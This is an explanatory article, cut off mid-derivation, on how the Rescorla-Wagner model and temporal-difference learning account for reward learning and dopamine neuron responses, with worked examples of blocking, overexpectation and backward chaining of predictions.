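# Temporal-difference learning, the Rescorla-Wagner model and the problem of backward chaining in reward prediction

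## Reward learning, prediction errors and dopamine neurons

Temporal-difference learning and the Rescorla-Wagner model are two mathematical accounts of how an animal or a machine learns to predict rewards. The psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published their model in 1972 to describe learning in laboratory animals. The computer scientists Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed temporal-difference learning in the 1980s, drawing on the same kind of animal experiment. Neuroscientists took up both in the 1990s because of a puzzling result in monkeys. Certain cells deep in the brain that release the chemical dopamine fire a brief burst when a monkey gets an unexpected drop of juice. Once a tone reliably comes before the juice, they fire in response to the tone instead of the juice.

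In *Importance of unpredictability for reward responses in primate dopamine neurons*, Schultz and Mirenowicz (1994) recorded from single dopamine neurons in two monkeys that had to react to a sound to earn a drop of liquid. Three quarters of the neurons responded to unannounced liquid delivered outside the task. While the monkeys were still learning the task, those neurons also responded to the liquid earned in it. Once the monkeys had mastered the task, the neurons responded to the sound instead. In *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997) described the same shift with a small light as the signal. They also reported that if the juice failed to come, firing dropped below its normal rate exactly when it was due.

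The missing burst at the juice is easier to explain than the burst at the tone. If the cells respond to surprise, they should not react to juice that the monkey fully expects, and the Rescorla-Wagner model predicts this. LibreTexts' *Dopamine and Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning*, an open textbook chapter, explains that the model does not predict the burst at the tone. Temporal-difference learning does, because it counts the reward still to come and passes predictions back from each moment to the one before. Critics doubt that this chain would work when delays vary and other events intervene.

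### Conditioning

In conditioning, an animal learns to respond to one event because another tends to follow it. The standard example is Ivan Pavlov's dogs, which salivated at a signal that had come before food. The cue (the "conditioned stimulus") is the neutral event, such as a tone. The reward (a pleasant "unconditioned stimulus") is the outcome that the animal values without training, such as juice.

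Schultz and colleagues define rewards by behaviour, as things that animals approach and consume, and that lead them to do more of whatever produced them. A reward's value depends on the animal's state, so juice is worth less to a monkey that has just drunk its fill. The distinction between cue and reward is also not sharp. In *Predictive Reward Signal of Dopamine Neurons*, Schultz (1998) argued that animals probably learn to value most foods, and that the taste of a food comes well before its benefit to the body. On that view, the taste of juice is itself a kind of cue, and what the experimenter calls the "reward" is the last event in the sequence that is easy to time.

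Experimenters present a cue followed by a reward over many trials. The delay is the time from the start of the cue to the reward. In *Tonic firing mode of midbrain dopamine neurons continuously tracks reward values changing*, for example, Wang, Toyoshima and colleagues (2021) showed two macaques a bar whose green area represented the amount of liquid on offer. The liquid always came 2.85 seconds after the bar appeared. The interval between trials also matters, because an animal could learn to predict when the cue would appear if that interval never varied. Schultz reported that after very long training on a rigid routine, dopamine neurons responded less to the cue, probably because events in one trial had come to predict the cue in the next.

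In classical (or Pavlovian) conditioning, the reward arrives whatever the animal does, while in instrumental conditioning the animal has to act to get it. The recordings with the sound and the light used instrumental conditioning, and in some of the trials without juice, the monkey got none because it had made a mistake. The cue signals the reward in both procedures, and the two learning models in their simplest form leave out the action.

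If a tone that used to predict juice keeps sounding without it, an animal gradually stops responding to the tone, which psychologists call extinction. Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, list extinction among the basic rules of conditioning, together with second-order conditioning, in which an animal learns to respond to a new cue because it is paired with an already trained one. For example, if a monkey has learned that a tone means juice, and an experimenter then pairs a light with the tone but leaves out the juice, the monkey starts to respond to the light. (The experimenter can't do this for long, because every tone without juice is also an extinction trial.) Juice never followed the light, so it cannot have trained the response directly. The prediction that the tone already evokes is the obvious candidate. This makes second-order conditioning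 important evidence for any theory in which one prediction trains another, and Dudhabhate and Costa count it among the findings that temporal-difference learning explains and the Rescorla-Wagner model does not.

In delay conditioning, the tone continues until the juice arrives. In trace conditioning, the tone stops earlier and leaves a silent gap. Despite the names, both involve a delay between the start of the tone and the juice. The macaque experiment used delay conditioning, since the bar stayed on the screen until the liquid came. In trace conditioning, something inside the animal has to persist after the tone ends. A learner that links the tone directly to the juice needs a memory of the tone that lasts until the juice comes, while a learner that passes predictions back moment by moment needs a way to tell one silent moment from the next.

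### Dopamine neurons, bursts and pauses

Neurons send electrical pulses, or spikes, down a long fibre called the axon. Dopamine neurons release dopamine from their axons when spikes arrive. The dopamine neurons relevant here are in the midbrain, mostly in the substantia nigra and the neighbouring ventral tegmental area. Their axons run forward to the frontal cortex and to the striatum, a large structure beneath the cortex involved in motivation and goal-directed behaviour. The review *Stress and the dopaminergic reward system* describes a rough division in which the substantia nigra sends axons to the upper (dorsal) striatum, while the ventral tegmental area sends them to the nucleus accumbens, in the lower striatum, and to the prefrontal cortex.

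According to Schultz, a macaque has only 80,000 to 116,000 dopamine neurons in the substantia nigra on each side of its brain, but 31 million neurons in the striatum on that side. Each dopamine neuron's axon branches to about 500,000 release sites, so nearly every neuron in the striatum receives dopamine.

A dopamine neuron at rest fires slowly, averaging between 3.2 and 3.8 spikes per second in the neurons that Wang and colleagues examined most closely. A burst is a brief rise above that rate, with several spikes close together. According to Schultz, it begins 50 to 110 milliseconds after the event and lasts less than 200 milliseconds, during which a resting neuron would fire less than once on average. Spikes 20 to 100 milliseconds apart raise the concentration of dopamine in the striatum much more than the same number of spikes 200 milliseconds apart, mainly because the mechanism that clears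 dopamine saturates. Schultz estimated that a burst shared by most of the neurons raises the concentration from a baseline of 5 to 10 nanomolar to between 150 and 400 nanomolar.

A pause is a brief drop below the resting rate, and it is harder to detect than a rise in firing. A neuron that fires three or four times a second is already silent for about a quarter of a second between spikes, so researchers have to align many trials to find the dip. The rate can rise to several times its resting level but cannot fall below zero, so the depth of a pause is a poor measure of how far the reward fell short of what was predicted.

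Dopamine neurons can also change their firing rate gradually. In the macaque experiment, 19 of 99 neurons steadily increased their firing rate while the green area of the bar grew, and 15 steadily decreased theirs while it shrank. The dispute over the two learning models mostly concerns the bursts and pauses.

In the experiments that Schultz and colleagues reviewed, 55 to 80 percent of dopamine neurons showed a given response, and one neuron's response looked much like another's. The neurons responded in the same way to a morsel of apple and a drop of juice. A puff of air on the hand or salt water in the mouth did not produce the typical burst, while a novel sight or sound could do so for a few presentations. Treating the whole population as the carrier of a single number now looks too simple, though this uniformity made it natural. Dudhabhate and Costa describe two decades of work showing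 that dopamine neurons with different targets behave differently. The pattern in the juice experiments seems clearest in neurons that run from the ventral tegmental area to the lower striatum, especially the nucleus accumbens.

### Prediction errors and the tone-and-juice example

A prediction error is the reward a learner receives minus the reward it predicted. Suppose a café starts serving a free biscuit with its coffee. On the first day, a customer expects no biscuit and gets one, so the error is positive. Two weeks later, the customer expects the biscuit and gets it, so the error is zero, even though the biscuit tastes just as good. When the biscuit is missing one morning, the error is negative, even though the customer was content with the same coffee a month before. In both learning models, a positive error raises the prediction, a negative error lowers it, and an error of zero leaves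 it unchanged.

A simplified version of the monkey experiment shows where this idea matches the neurons' activity and where it doesn't. Each trial consists of half-second steps. A tone sounds at step 1, one unit of juice arrives at step 5, and nothing happens in between. The interval before the next tone is long and irregular, so nothing predicts the tone. An untrained monkey predicts no juice at any step, while a fully trained one predicts one unit at step 5 and none at the other steps.

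| Trial | Juice minus prediction at the tone (step 1) | Neurons at the tone | Juice minus prediction at step 5 | Neurons at step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 − 0 = 0 | no burst | 1 − 0 = 1 | burst |
| After training | 0 − 0 = 0 | burst | 1 − 1 = 0 | no change |
| After training, juice left out | 0 − 0 = 0 | burst | 0 − 1 = −1 | pause |

The subtraction matches the neurons' firing at step 5 in every row, but it doesn't match their firing at the tone (step 1) once the monkey has learned anything. The monkey neither receives nor expects juice then, so the error is zero, yet the neurons fire.

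Temporal-difference learning solves this problem by changing what the learner predicts. The prediction covers all the juice still to come in the trial, so it rises at the tone, because the monkey had no particular reason to expect juice soon until then. The dopamine neurons' burst at the tone therefore signals a prediction error like any other.

### The chain from the juice back to the tone

The remaining questions are how the tone comes to trigger a burst when the juice arrives four steps later, and whether a step-by-step chain of predictions could produce this outcome outside the laboratory.

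In temporal-difference learning each estimate trains the one before it. The juice at step 5 first teaches the learner to expect juice at step 4. On later trials the expectation at step 4 teaches step 3, and so on back to the tone, where the process stops because nothing predicts the tone. This is backward chaining. (The term also names a training procedure that teaches a task from its last step to its first, and a method of logical inference that works from a goal back to known facts; neither has any bearing here.)

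The burst at the tone could result from backward chaining, or from the brain keeping the tone in memory for two seconds and linking it directly to the juice. The simplest form of chaining should produce prediction errors at steps 4, 3 and 2 during training, while a direct link should not. Recordings from the middle of training are therefore more useful for distinguishing the two explanations than recordings from the end.

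Backward chaining depends on repetition. Each moment's prediction is learned from the next moment's, so roughly the same sequence of internal states has to recur from trial to trial. A fixed delay of 2.85 seconds in front of a screen makes that easy. A monkey in a forest may hear a branch creak and find fallen fruit two seconds later, or thirty, with birdsong and other monkeys in between, so it is much less clear which moment counts as the one before the fruit. Even when the delay is fixed, the learner has to distinguish between moments in which nothing happens. Schultz and colleagues gave every moment after the light its own label in their model, and acknowledged that nobody knew how the brain constructs such labels.

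It is unsettled whether temporal-difference learning is the right theory of dopamine. Dudhabhate and Costa expect researchers to either significantly improve the framework or abandon it, but the challenges they consider strongest concern a different assumption, that dopamine signals only errors in predicting the value of rewards.

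## The Rescorla-Wagner model, 1968 to 1972

Until the late 1960s, most psychologists assumed that an animal would connect a cue with an outcome if the two occurred close together often enough. *The widespread influence of the Rescorla-Wagner model* (Siegel and Allan, 1996) describes how several laboratories challenged this assumption at about the same time. Rescorla argued in 1967 that the correlation between cue and outcome mattered, not the number of pairings. Wagner and colleagues at Yale found cases in which animals learned little about a cue despite many pairings. The clearest case came from Leon Kamin at McMaster University, who called it blocking.

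### Kamin's blocking experiments

In *Predictability, Surprise, Attention, and Conditioning*, Kamin (1967) used electric shock as the outcome instead of a reward. Hungry rats pressed a bar for food, and four times in each two-hour session a noise, a light or both came on for three minutes and ended in a half-second shock. A frightened rat presses less, so Kamin measured fear with a "suppression ratio", B/(A + B), where B is the number of presses during the cue and A the number in the three minutes before it. The ratio is 0.50 if the rat ignores the cue and 0 if it stops pressing.

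In the main experiment, rats first learned that the noise signaled shock, then had eight trials in which the noise and light came on together before the same shock. Kamin then presented the light alone.

| First stage | Second stage | Median ratio to the light alone |
|---|---|---|
| Noise, 1 mA shock (16 trials) | Noise and light, 1 mA shock (8 trials) | 0.45 |
| None | Noise and light, 1 mA shock (8 trials) | 0.05 |
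| Noise, 1 mA shock (24 trials) | None | 0.44 |
| Noise, 1 mA shock (16 trials) | Noise and light, 4 mA shock (8 trials) | 0.14 |
| Noise, 4 mA shock (8 trials) | Noise and light, 4 mA shock (8 trials) | 0.36 |

The rats in the top two rows had the same eight pairings of light and shock. Those without earlier training feared the light intensely, while those already trained on the noise feared it no more than rats that had never experienced light and shock together. If pairing were enough to cause learning, the two groups should have scored about the same.

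The rats noticed the added light, contrary to Kamin's first guess that they were too taken up with the noise. Of 153 rats trained on the noise, 106 pressed relatively more on the first trial with the light, before they could have learned anything about it from a shock, and the median ratio rose from 0.02 to 0.15. But the light was redundant, because the noise already predicted the shock. To make the light informative, Kamin raised the shock from 1 to 4 milliamperes when he added the light, and most of the blocking disappeared (0.14). A strong shock from the start did not have this effect (0.36), so the change in the shock mattered, not its strength. To explain these results, Kamin proposed that an animal learns from a shock only if the shock surprises it.

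Kamin also speculated that an unexpected shock might make the animal scan back over its memory of recent events, a process he called "retrospective contemplation" of the cue. Rescorla and Wagner kept the idea that learning depends on surprise but did not include the backward scan in their model.

### The equation

Rescorla had by then moved to Yale to work with Wagner. According to Siegel and Allan, the two presented their model in May 1969 at a conference at McMaster, with Kamin among the participants. Rescorla and Wagner (1972), in *A theory of Pavlovian conditioning*, published it in the volume that came out of the conference. After each trial, every cue that was present changes by

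ΔV_i = α_i β (λ − ΣV)

- V_i is the associative strength of cue i, meaning how strongly that cue leads the animal to expect the outcome. ΔV_i is the change in it on one trial.
- α_i is the salience of the cue, between 0 and 1. A bright light has a higher α than a dim one.
- β, also between 0 and 1, depends on the outcome. It can take one value for trials with the outcome and another for trials without it.
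- λ is the total associative strength that the outcome can support. It is larger for a larger outcome, and zero when there is none.
- ΣV is the sum of the strengths of all the cues present on the trial, and so the animal's overall prediction.

The term in brackets is the prediction error, and the product α_i β is the learning rate. The associative strengths of cues absent from the trial do not change.

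Most of the model's power comes from summing the strengths of all the cues on a trial. *PALMS* (Fixman, Abati and colleagues, 2026), which introduces software for simulating models of conditioning, notes that earlier equations by Clark Hull and by Robert Bush and Frederick Mosteller compared the outcome with the strength of one cue at a time. Under such a rule, the light in Kamin's experiment would have started with zero strength and a large error of its own, so it would have gained strength at full speed whatever the rats knew about the noise. In the Rescorla-Wagner model, all the cues on a trial share one error, so they compete for strength.

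Engineers already had this equation. Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff published it in 1960 for training adaptive circuits, and it is now usually called the delta rule or the least-mean-squares rule. Its derivation takes a few lines. Let x_i be 1 if cue i is present and 0 if it is absent, let w_i be the weight of that cue, and let the prediction be v = Σ w_i x_i. If the reward is r, the squared error is (r − v)², and its slope with respect to w_i is −2(r − v)x_i. The learner can reduce the error by moving each weight a small step down the slope:

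Δw_i = ε (r − v) x_i

where ε is the step size, with the factor of 2 folded in. Writing V for w, λ for r and α_i β for ε gives the Rescorla-Wagner equation. (Different saliences just mean that each cue has its own step size.)

The Rescorla-Wagner rule describes how rats learn, but it is also a reasonable way to estimate the weights that relate cues to reward. In *A Unifying Probabilistic View of Associative Learning*, Gershman (2015) showed that the rule converges on the weights that make the observed rewards most probable if the true weights are constant, the noise is Gaussian, and the learning rate shrinks in the right way over trials. With a single cue and a learning rate of 1/n on trial n, the prediction is the average of all the rewards so far. A fixed learning rate gives more weight to recent trials, which is probably more useful to an animal if the world keeps changing.

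### Four worked cases

Suppose that a drop of juice has λ = 1 and that every cue has a learning rate of 0.2.

**Acquisition.** A tone comes before juice on every trial.

| Trial | Prediction before | Error | Change | Prediction after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.128 | 0.488 |
| 4 | 0.488 | 0.512 | 0.102 | 0.590 |
| 5 | 0.590 | 0.410 | 0.082 | 0.672 |

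Each trial closes a fifth of the remaining gap, so the prediction after n trials is 1 − 0.8ⁿ, or about 0.89 after ten. Learning is fast at first and then levels off, as it does in many conditioning experiments. In extinction, the experimenter then leaves out the juice, so λ falls to zero and the prediction loses a fifth of its value on each trial.

**Blocking.** Cue A, the tone, has reached 1. The experimenter adds a light, X, which starts at 0, and gives the usual juice. The total prediction is 1 + 0 = 1, so the error is 1 − 1 = 0 and the light gains nothing, however many trials follow. The model also accounts for Kamin's variations. If training on A stops after four trials, at 0.59, the two cues share the remaining error of 0.41, and X ends at about 0.2. Kamin found partial blocking when the first stage was too short for full learning. His experiment with the stronger shock corresponds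 to doubling λ when the light appears, which creates an error of 1, and X ends at 0.5.

The model predicts that the rats learn nothing about the light on any of the eight trials with both cues. But with a more sensitive test, Kamin found that they had learned a little on the first trial, and nothing measurable on the next seven. He attributed this to the unfamiliar light briefly weakening the rats' fear, which made the shock that followed slightly surprising.

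**Overexpectation.** The tone and the light have each reached 1 in separate training. The experimenter now presents them together with the usual single drop of juice. The total prediction is 2, the error is 1 − 2 = −1, and each cue falls to 0.8. On the next trial the total is 1.6 and each falls to 0.68, then to 0.608, and so on until both settle at 0.5. (If the tone were twice as salient as the light, it would take two thirds of the loss, and the cues would end at about 0.33 and 0.67.)

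Rescorla found experimentally that, surprisingly, an animal can lose some of its response to a cue that has always brought juice. A review by Yael Niv and Geoffrey Schoenbaum lists this effect, called overexpectation, among those the model predicted before anyone knew of them (page reprinted in Schwartz's lecture slides, *Reinforcement Learning*, 2020). This prediction is stronger evidence for the model than its fit to Kamin's blocking data, because it would be easy to build an equation around blocking after the fact.

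In conditioned inhibition, the tone brings juice when it comes alone but not when the light accompanies it, and the experimenter mixes the two kinds of trial. The tone's value starts at 1 and the light's at 0. The first trial with both cues has an error of 0 − 1 = −1, which takes the tone to 0.8 and the light to −0.2. The next trial with the tone alone raises the tone to 0.84. Another trial with both leaves them at 0.712 and −0.328. Learning stops only when neither kind of trial produces an error, which requires the tone to equal 1 and the two cues to sum to 0, so the light must end at −1.

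A negative strength means that the light has become a signal for the absence of juice. Experimenters check this by presenting the light together with another cue they have trained separately. As Gershman describes, animals respond less to the combination than to the trained cue alone.

### Time within a trial

The model updates once per trial and treats the trial as a single event. It therefore does not distinguish a tone that starts half a second before the juice from one that starts ten seconds before it, or short intervals between trials from long ones. It also does not predict when in the trial the animal will respond.

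Cutting the trial into short steps and applying the equation at each one is not enough, as Gershman explains. In trace conditioning, the tone is absent at the only step with an error, so it gains no associative strength, yet animals do learn in this procedure. A memory of the tone that fades over a few seconds, an idea that goes back to Pavlov and Hull, would solve that problem. But the error at the tone would still be zero, so the model cannot account for the dopamine burst there.

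Time is also a problem for one of the model's apparent successes. In Rescorla's random procedure, tones and outcomes occur independently of each other, and the animal learns little about the tone even if some of them coincide. Siegel and Allan describe how the model accounts for this by treating the surroundings as another cue. Suppose that juice arrives in 30 percent of all periods, with or without the tone. The prediction from the cage alone then reaches 0.3. Because the correct prediction for the cage and tone together is also 0.3, the cage blocks the tone, whose own prediction ends at zero.

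This works on paper because someone has divided the session into periods. But nothing in the cage marks where one period without a tone ends and the next begins, and an animal can't register that juice hasn't come unless it has some idea of when it was due. Gallistel (2021), in *Robert Rescorla*, argues that Rescorla's early experiments showed that animals learn from the information that events at one time carry about events at another, and that the 1972 model ignored this insight. This seems a fair criticism of the equation, though the equation did let other researchers calculate predictions.

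### Second-order cues and familiar cues

In second-order conditioning, a light paired with a trained tone comes to evoke the response without any juice, but the model predicts the opposite. Start with the tone at 1 and the light at 0, and let the learning rates be 0.2 as before:

- On the first trial with both cues the prediction is 1 and the juice is 0. The error is −1, so the tone falls to 0.8 and the light to −0.2.
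- On the next trial the prediction is 0.6. The tone falls to 0.68 and the light to −0.32.
- With further trials the tone approaches 0.5 and the light −0.5, where they cancel out.

The light's associative strength never becomes positive. If the experimenter keeps the tone strong by occasionally pairing it with juice, the light's strength falls to −1, because the procedure is then identical to the one for conditioned inhibition. Dividing the trial into steps, with the light just before the tone, does not make the light's strength positive either. The light then occurs at a step with no juice and no expectation of juice, so the error is zero and the light's strength does not change.

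Muñiz-Diez, Muñiz-Moreno and Loy (2021), in *Second-Order Conditioning and Conditioned Inhibition in Different Moments of the Same Training*, report that the same mixture of trials can make the added cue either excitatory or inhibitory for animals, and call this a challenge for most current theories. Excitation tends to appear after few trials and inhibition after many. The Rescorla-Wagner model is therefore roughly right about the result of long training, but it fails to predict the early excitation. It lacks a way for the tone's learned value to act as a reward in its own right.

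The model's failure to explain latent inhibition is simpler. If an experimenter plays a tone many times with no consequence and then pairs it with juice, the animal learns more slowly than it would with a new tone. In the model, the early trials have a prediction of 0 and a reward of 0, so the error is 0 and the tone's associative strength stays at 0, the same as a new tone's. The model also has a fixed α for each cue, so familiarity cannot make the tone less noticeable.

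Later theorists therefore let α change. In Nicholas Mackintosh's 1975 theory, animals attend most to the cues that have predicted best. In John Pearce and Geoffrey Hall's theory, they attend most to cues whose consequences are uncertain. Fixman and colleagues note that the two theories make conflicting predictions in many situations and that each has experimental support. On Pearce and Hall's view, a tone that is reliably followed by nothing soon stops attracting attention, which would explain latent inhibition.

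Two further failures concern what happens after training:

- An inhibitory cue that appears alone, without juice, should lose its inhibition. Its strength is −1 and the juice is 0, so the error is 0 − (−1) = 1, and repeated trials should bring the cue back to zero. Oxford University Press' *Chapter 4 Summary*, from a textbook on learning, lists this among the model's wrong predictions.
- Only cues that are present should change. Kamin's results agreed with this, since extinguishing fear of the noise after the trials with both cues did not bring out any fear of the light. Gershman cites later experiments in which the same manipulation did restore responding to the blocked cue, and others in which further training on one cue weakened its absent partner.

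### Why researchers still use it

Specialists have known about most of these problems for decades, and Dudhabhate and Costa say some were apparent from the start. Yet Fixman and colleagues describe the model as the obligatory baseline for any new theory of Pavlovian conditioning, and say its 1972 presentation is consistently among the ten most cited papers in experimental psychology. *PALMS* includes the original model alongside three attentional ones and a new variant with a changeable learning rate.

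The Rescorla-Wagner model has lasted partly because its replacements aren't clearly better. In *Assessment of the Rescorla-Wagner model* (1995), quoted by Siegel and Allan, Ralph Miller, Robert Barnet and Nicholas Grahame judged that the newer models were all either highly complex or had lists of failures at least as long. A researcher who wants to know whether an effect needs a new mechanism can quickly work out the Rescorla-Wagner prediction by hand, and learns something if the results don't match it. Dudhabhate and Costa credit the model's success to this simplicity, its timing, and how easily researchers could apply it across tasks and species.

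The Rescorla-Wagner model also works outside animal learning. Siegel and Allan describe an experiment by Mark Gluck and Gordon Bower in which people learned to diagnose imaginary patients with either a common or a rare disease. Patients with one symptom were equally likely to have either disease, but people who saw the symptom chose the rare one more often. A simple network that learned by the model's rule made the same mistake.

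*Why is the Rescorla-Wagner model so influential?* (2023) attributes the model's influence to learning theorists' long search for laws that hold across many kinds of learning. Yau and McNally argue in *The Rescorla-Wagner model, prediction error, and fear learning* (2023) that the experimental designs behind the model, such as blocking, the best known, remain powerful tools for working out the mechanisms of fear learning. Modellers of the dopamine system have also reused the equation, notably in PVLV, a 2007 model that predicts rewards without passing predictions back through time.

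## Temporal-difference learning, 1981 to 1990

In 1981, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto of the University of Massachusetts pointed out that the Rescorla-Wagner equation was nearly identical to Widrow and Hoff's engineering rule. They also proposed a model that learned at every moment instead of once per trial. This model had serious faults, and in 1987 they replaced it with the first temporal-difference model of conditioning.

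In *A Temporal-Difference Model of Classical Conditioning* (1987), Sutton and Barto called models that update within a trial "real-time" models. Unlike the Rescorla-Wagner model, a real-time model can predict how the delay between cue and reward affects learning, and researchers can compare its moment-by-moment quantities with recordings from neurons.

### The 1981 model and its flaw

The 1981 model, which owed a lot to the earlier work of Harry Klopf, describes a simplified neuron. Each cue i has an input x_i, which is 1 while the cue is on and 0 otherwise, and an adjustable weight w_i. The reward has its own input with a fixed positive weight. The output y is the weighted sum of all the inputs, and at each step the weights change by

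Δw_i = c (y(t) − y(t−1)) x̄_i(t)

Here c is a learning rate and x̄_i is a trace, a fading average of the cue's recent input. The trace keeps an input eligible for change, so a tone that has stopped can still gain strength when the juice arrives.

Changes in the output drive learning. A trained tone raises the output when it starts, and this rise can train another cue that came shortly before it. But the model treats reward the same way, so juice that raises the output by 1 when it begins lowers it by 1 when it ends. When the tone and the juice end together, as they often do in delay conditioning, the tone's trace is still climbing while the juice flows, so the tone loses more associative strength when the juice ends than it gained when the juice began. John Moore and colleagues found in 1986 that the model then predicts no positive learning at any delay. Sutton and Barto had avoided the problem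 in their original simulations by using a reward so long that the cue's trace faded to zero before the reward ended.

In the 1987 model, the presence of the reward drives learning, and its beginning and end have no special role. Sutton and Barto took the reward out of the weighted sum, leaving a sum P over the cues alone (set to zero if negative), and changed the rule to

Δw_i = c (r(t) + γP(t) − P(t−1)) x̄_i(t)

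where r(t) is the strength of the reward at time t and γ is a number they set to 0.95 in all their simulations. The start of a trained cue still raises P, so it can still train an earlier cue.

### Value and the temporal-difference error

Sutton (1988), in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, illustrated what P predicts with a forecaster who estimates each day whether it will rain on Saturday. A conventional learner waits until Saturday and compares every estimate with the weather, whereas a temporal-difference learner compares each estimate with the next day's. If the forecaster gives a 50 percent chance on Monday and 75 percent on Tuesday, the temporal-difference learner raises its prediction for days like Monday at once, whether or not it later rains.

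Rain on Saturday is a single outcome, but an animal may collect several rewards at different times. The quantity to predict is therefore the value, the expected sum of future rewards, with later rewards counting for less:

V(t) = E[r(t) + γr(t+1) + γ²r(t+2) + …]

E means the average over what might happen, and r(t) is now the reward that arrives between moment t and moment t+1. In the tone-and-juice example, the juice that arrives at step 5 therefore counts as r(4). (Niv and Schoenbaum's review, reprinted in Schwartz's slides, labels each reward by the moment it arrives and so writes t+1 where this formula has t. The difference is only in notation.)

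The discount factor γ sets how much weight the learner gives to later rewards. With γ = 0.95, a reward 14 steps later counts for about half as much as an immediate one. Discounting also keeps the sum of future rewards finite when the rewards never end. Sutton gives the example of an investor in a company that earns income every year and never goes out of business. Without discounting, the investor's total return would be infinite.

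Every term after the first contains at least one factor of γ, which can come outside a bracket:

V(t) = E[r(t) + γ(r(t+1) + γr(t+2) + …)]

The inner bracket is the sum that defines the value at the next moment. If the sequence of events is fixed, the average can be dropped, which leaves

V(t) = r(t) + γV(t+1)

Correct values satisfy this equation at every moment. A learner's estimates usually don't, and the mismatch is the temporal-difference error:

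δ(t) = r(t) + γV(t+1) − V(t)

The learner then corrects its earlier estimate by a fraction of the error, V(t) ← V(t) + αδ(t).

The error is positive if an unexpected reward arrives or if the learner suddenly predicts more future reward. The learner can't work out δ(t) until it reaches moment t+1, so an error caused by a tone occurs when the tone sounds. Suppose a trained monkey values the moment before the tone at 0 and the tone at 1. No juice arrives at the tone, so with γ = 1 the error there is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1.

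When several cues are present, V is the sum of their weights, as in the Rescorla-Wagner model, and each weight changes by αδx_i. Because the cues share one error, the Rescorla-Wagner explanations of blocking and overexpectation still apply. Setting γ to 0 removes the next prediction from the error and leaves δ(t) = r(t) − V(t), which, as Gershman notes, is the Rescorla-Wagner error. The rule then updates the weights once per moment, and V comes to predict only rewards that arrive in the next step. In the example, step 4 would come to predict the juice, but the tone at step 1 would never gain value.

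Learning from successive predictions predates this work. Ian Witten proposed updating discounted predictions from the mismatch between successive predictions in 1977, and Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program adjusted its evaluation of each position toward its evaluation of the next. Samuel's program illustrates why the reward term matters. It had no fixed value for a won or lost game, so it could have made its evaluations consistent by rating every position equally. Samuel found that the program sometimes got worse with extensive self-play, and that setting its largest weight to zero helped it recover. Sutton suggests that its evaluations had drifted toward values that changed little during a game and had little to do with winning.

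Dynamic programming, a method for planning decisions whose consequences come later, also uses this recursion. Barto, Sutton and Watkins point out in *Sequential Decision Problems and Neural Networks* that dynamic programming can solve such problems given an accurate model of the underlying system. A temporal-difference learner doesn't need such a model, because it uses the state that actually comes next as a sample of what tends to come next.

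### The complete serial compound

The error rule does not specify how the learner represents each moment. In the 1987 simulations, each cue had one input and one weight for its whole duration, so it contributed the same amount to the prediction at its start as it did a tenth of a second before the reward. Such a model can't learn, for example, that juice comes exactly two seconds after a tone begins.

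Gershman credits Sutton and Barto's 1990 chapter on conditioning with the solution that became standard, the complete serial compound. It divides a cue into components, each of which is active for a single time step and has its own weight. For the four steps from the tone to the moment before the juice, the inputs are:

| Step | Input |
|---|---|
| 1 (tone starts) | (1, 0, 0, 0) |
| 2 | (0, 1, 0, 0) |
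| 3 | (0, 0, 1, 0) |
| 4 | (0, 0, 0, 1) |

Only one component is active at a time, so the value of a step is the weight of its component. The learner in effect treats each step since the tone began as a separate state with its own value. If the components continue after the tone stops, trace conditioning works the same way as delay conditioning, because the silent steps have components too.

This representation makes the model's timing exact, but it assumes that the brain already has a reliable clock that starts at every cue. It also doesn't generalize between neighbouring moments, so learning that juice follows step 4 provides no information about step 3, even if the two are only a few milliseconds apart.

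In *SSCC TD*, Mondragón, Gray and colleagues (2014) describe the complete serial compound as standard in studies of dopamine and as the prevailing version of the theory in research on associative learning. They note that "compound" is confusing, because psychologists normally use it for several cues presented together, and here it refers to the successive parts of one cue. Other representations include a single input per cue and a set of overlapping "microstimuli", so an experiment that contradicts the complete serial compound doesn't necessarily contradict the temporal-difference error.

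### The chain, worked in full

In one example, a tone sounds at step 1 and one unit of juice arrives at step 5. The learning rate is 0.2, γ = 1, and all values start at zero. The value before the tone stays at zero because the interval between trials is long and irregular.

On the first trial, the learner moves from step 1 to step 4 without any error, since every value is zero. The juice then produces an error of 1, which raises the value of step 4 to 0.2. On the second trial, the move from step 3, with a value of 0, to step 4 produces an error of 0.2, which raises the value of step 3 to 0.04. The juice still produces an error of 0.8, which raises the value of step 4 to 0.36. The value of step 2 first rises above zero on the third trial, and that of the tone on the fourth.

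| After trial | Value at step 1 (tone) | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.200 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.040 | 0.360 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.008 | 0.104 | 0.488 |
| 4 | 0.002 | 0.027 | 0.181 | 0.590 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.058 | 0.263 | 0.672 |
| 10 | 0.121 | 0.322 | 0.624 | 0.893 |
| 20 | 0.589 | 0.794 | 0.931 | 0.988 |
| 40 | 0.972 | 0.992 | 0.999 | 1.000 |

The numbers for step 4 match the Rescorla-Wagner acquisition curve for a tone paired directly with juice. Each earlier step follows a delayed version of that curve, because its value is updated from the value of the next step, which is still changing.

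The prediction errors on selected trials are:

| During trial | Error at step 1 (tone) | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 (juice) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.800 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.040 | 0.320 | 0.640 |
| 6 | 0.007 | 0.051 | 0.205 | 0.410 | 0.328 |
| 11 | 0.121 | 0.201 | 0.302 | 0.268 | 0.107 |
| 21 | 0.589 | 0.205 | 0.137 | 0.058 | 0.012 |
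| 41 | 0.972 | 0.021 | 0.006 | 0.001 | 0.000 |

The errors in each row add up to 1, apart from rounding. Learning moves the error to earlier steps but doesn't reduce the total, because nothing predicts the tone. If the experimenter leaves out the juice after trial 40, the error at step 5, when the juice was due, is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1.

There is a simple formula for these values. Let V_n(k) be the value k steps before the juice after n trials, so that step 4 is k = 1 and the tone is k = 4. The learner updates each state on the way to the next one, before the next one has changed on that trial. The new value is therefore a mixture of two values from the previous trial:

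V_n(k) = (1 − α)V_{n−1}(k) + αV_{n−1}(k−1)

For k = 1, the juice takes the place of the next value, so V(0) is fixed at 1.

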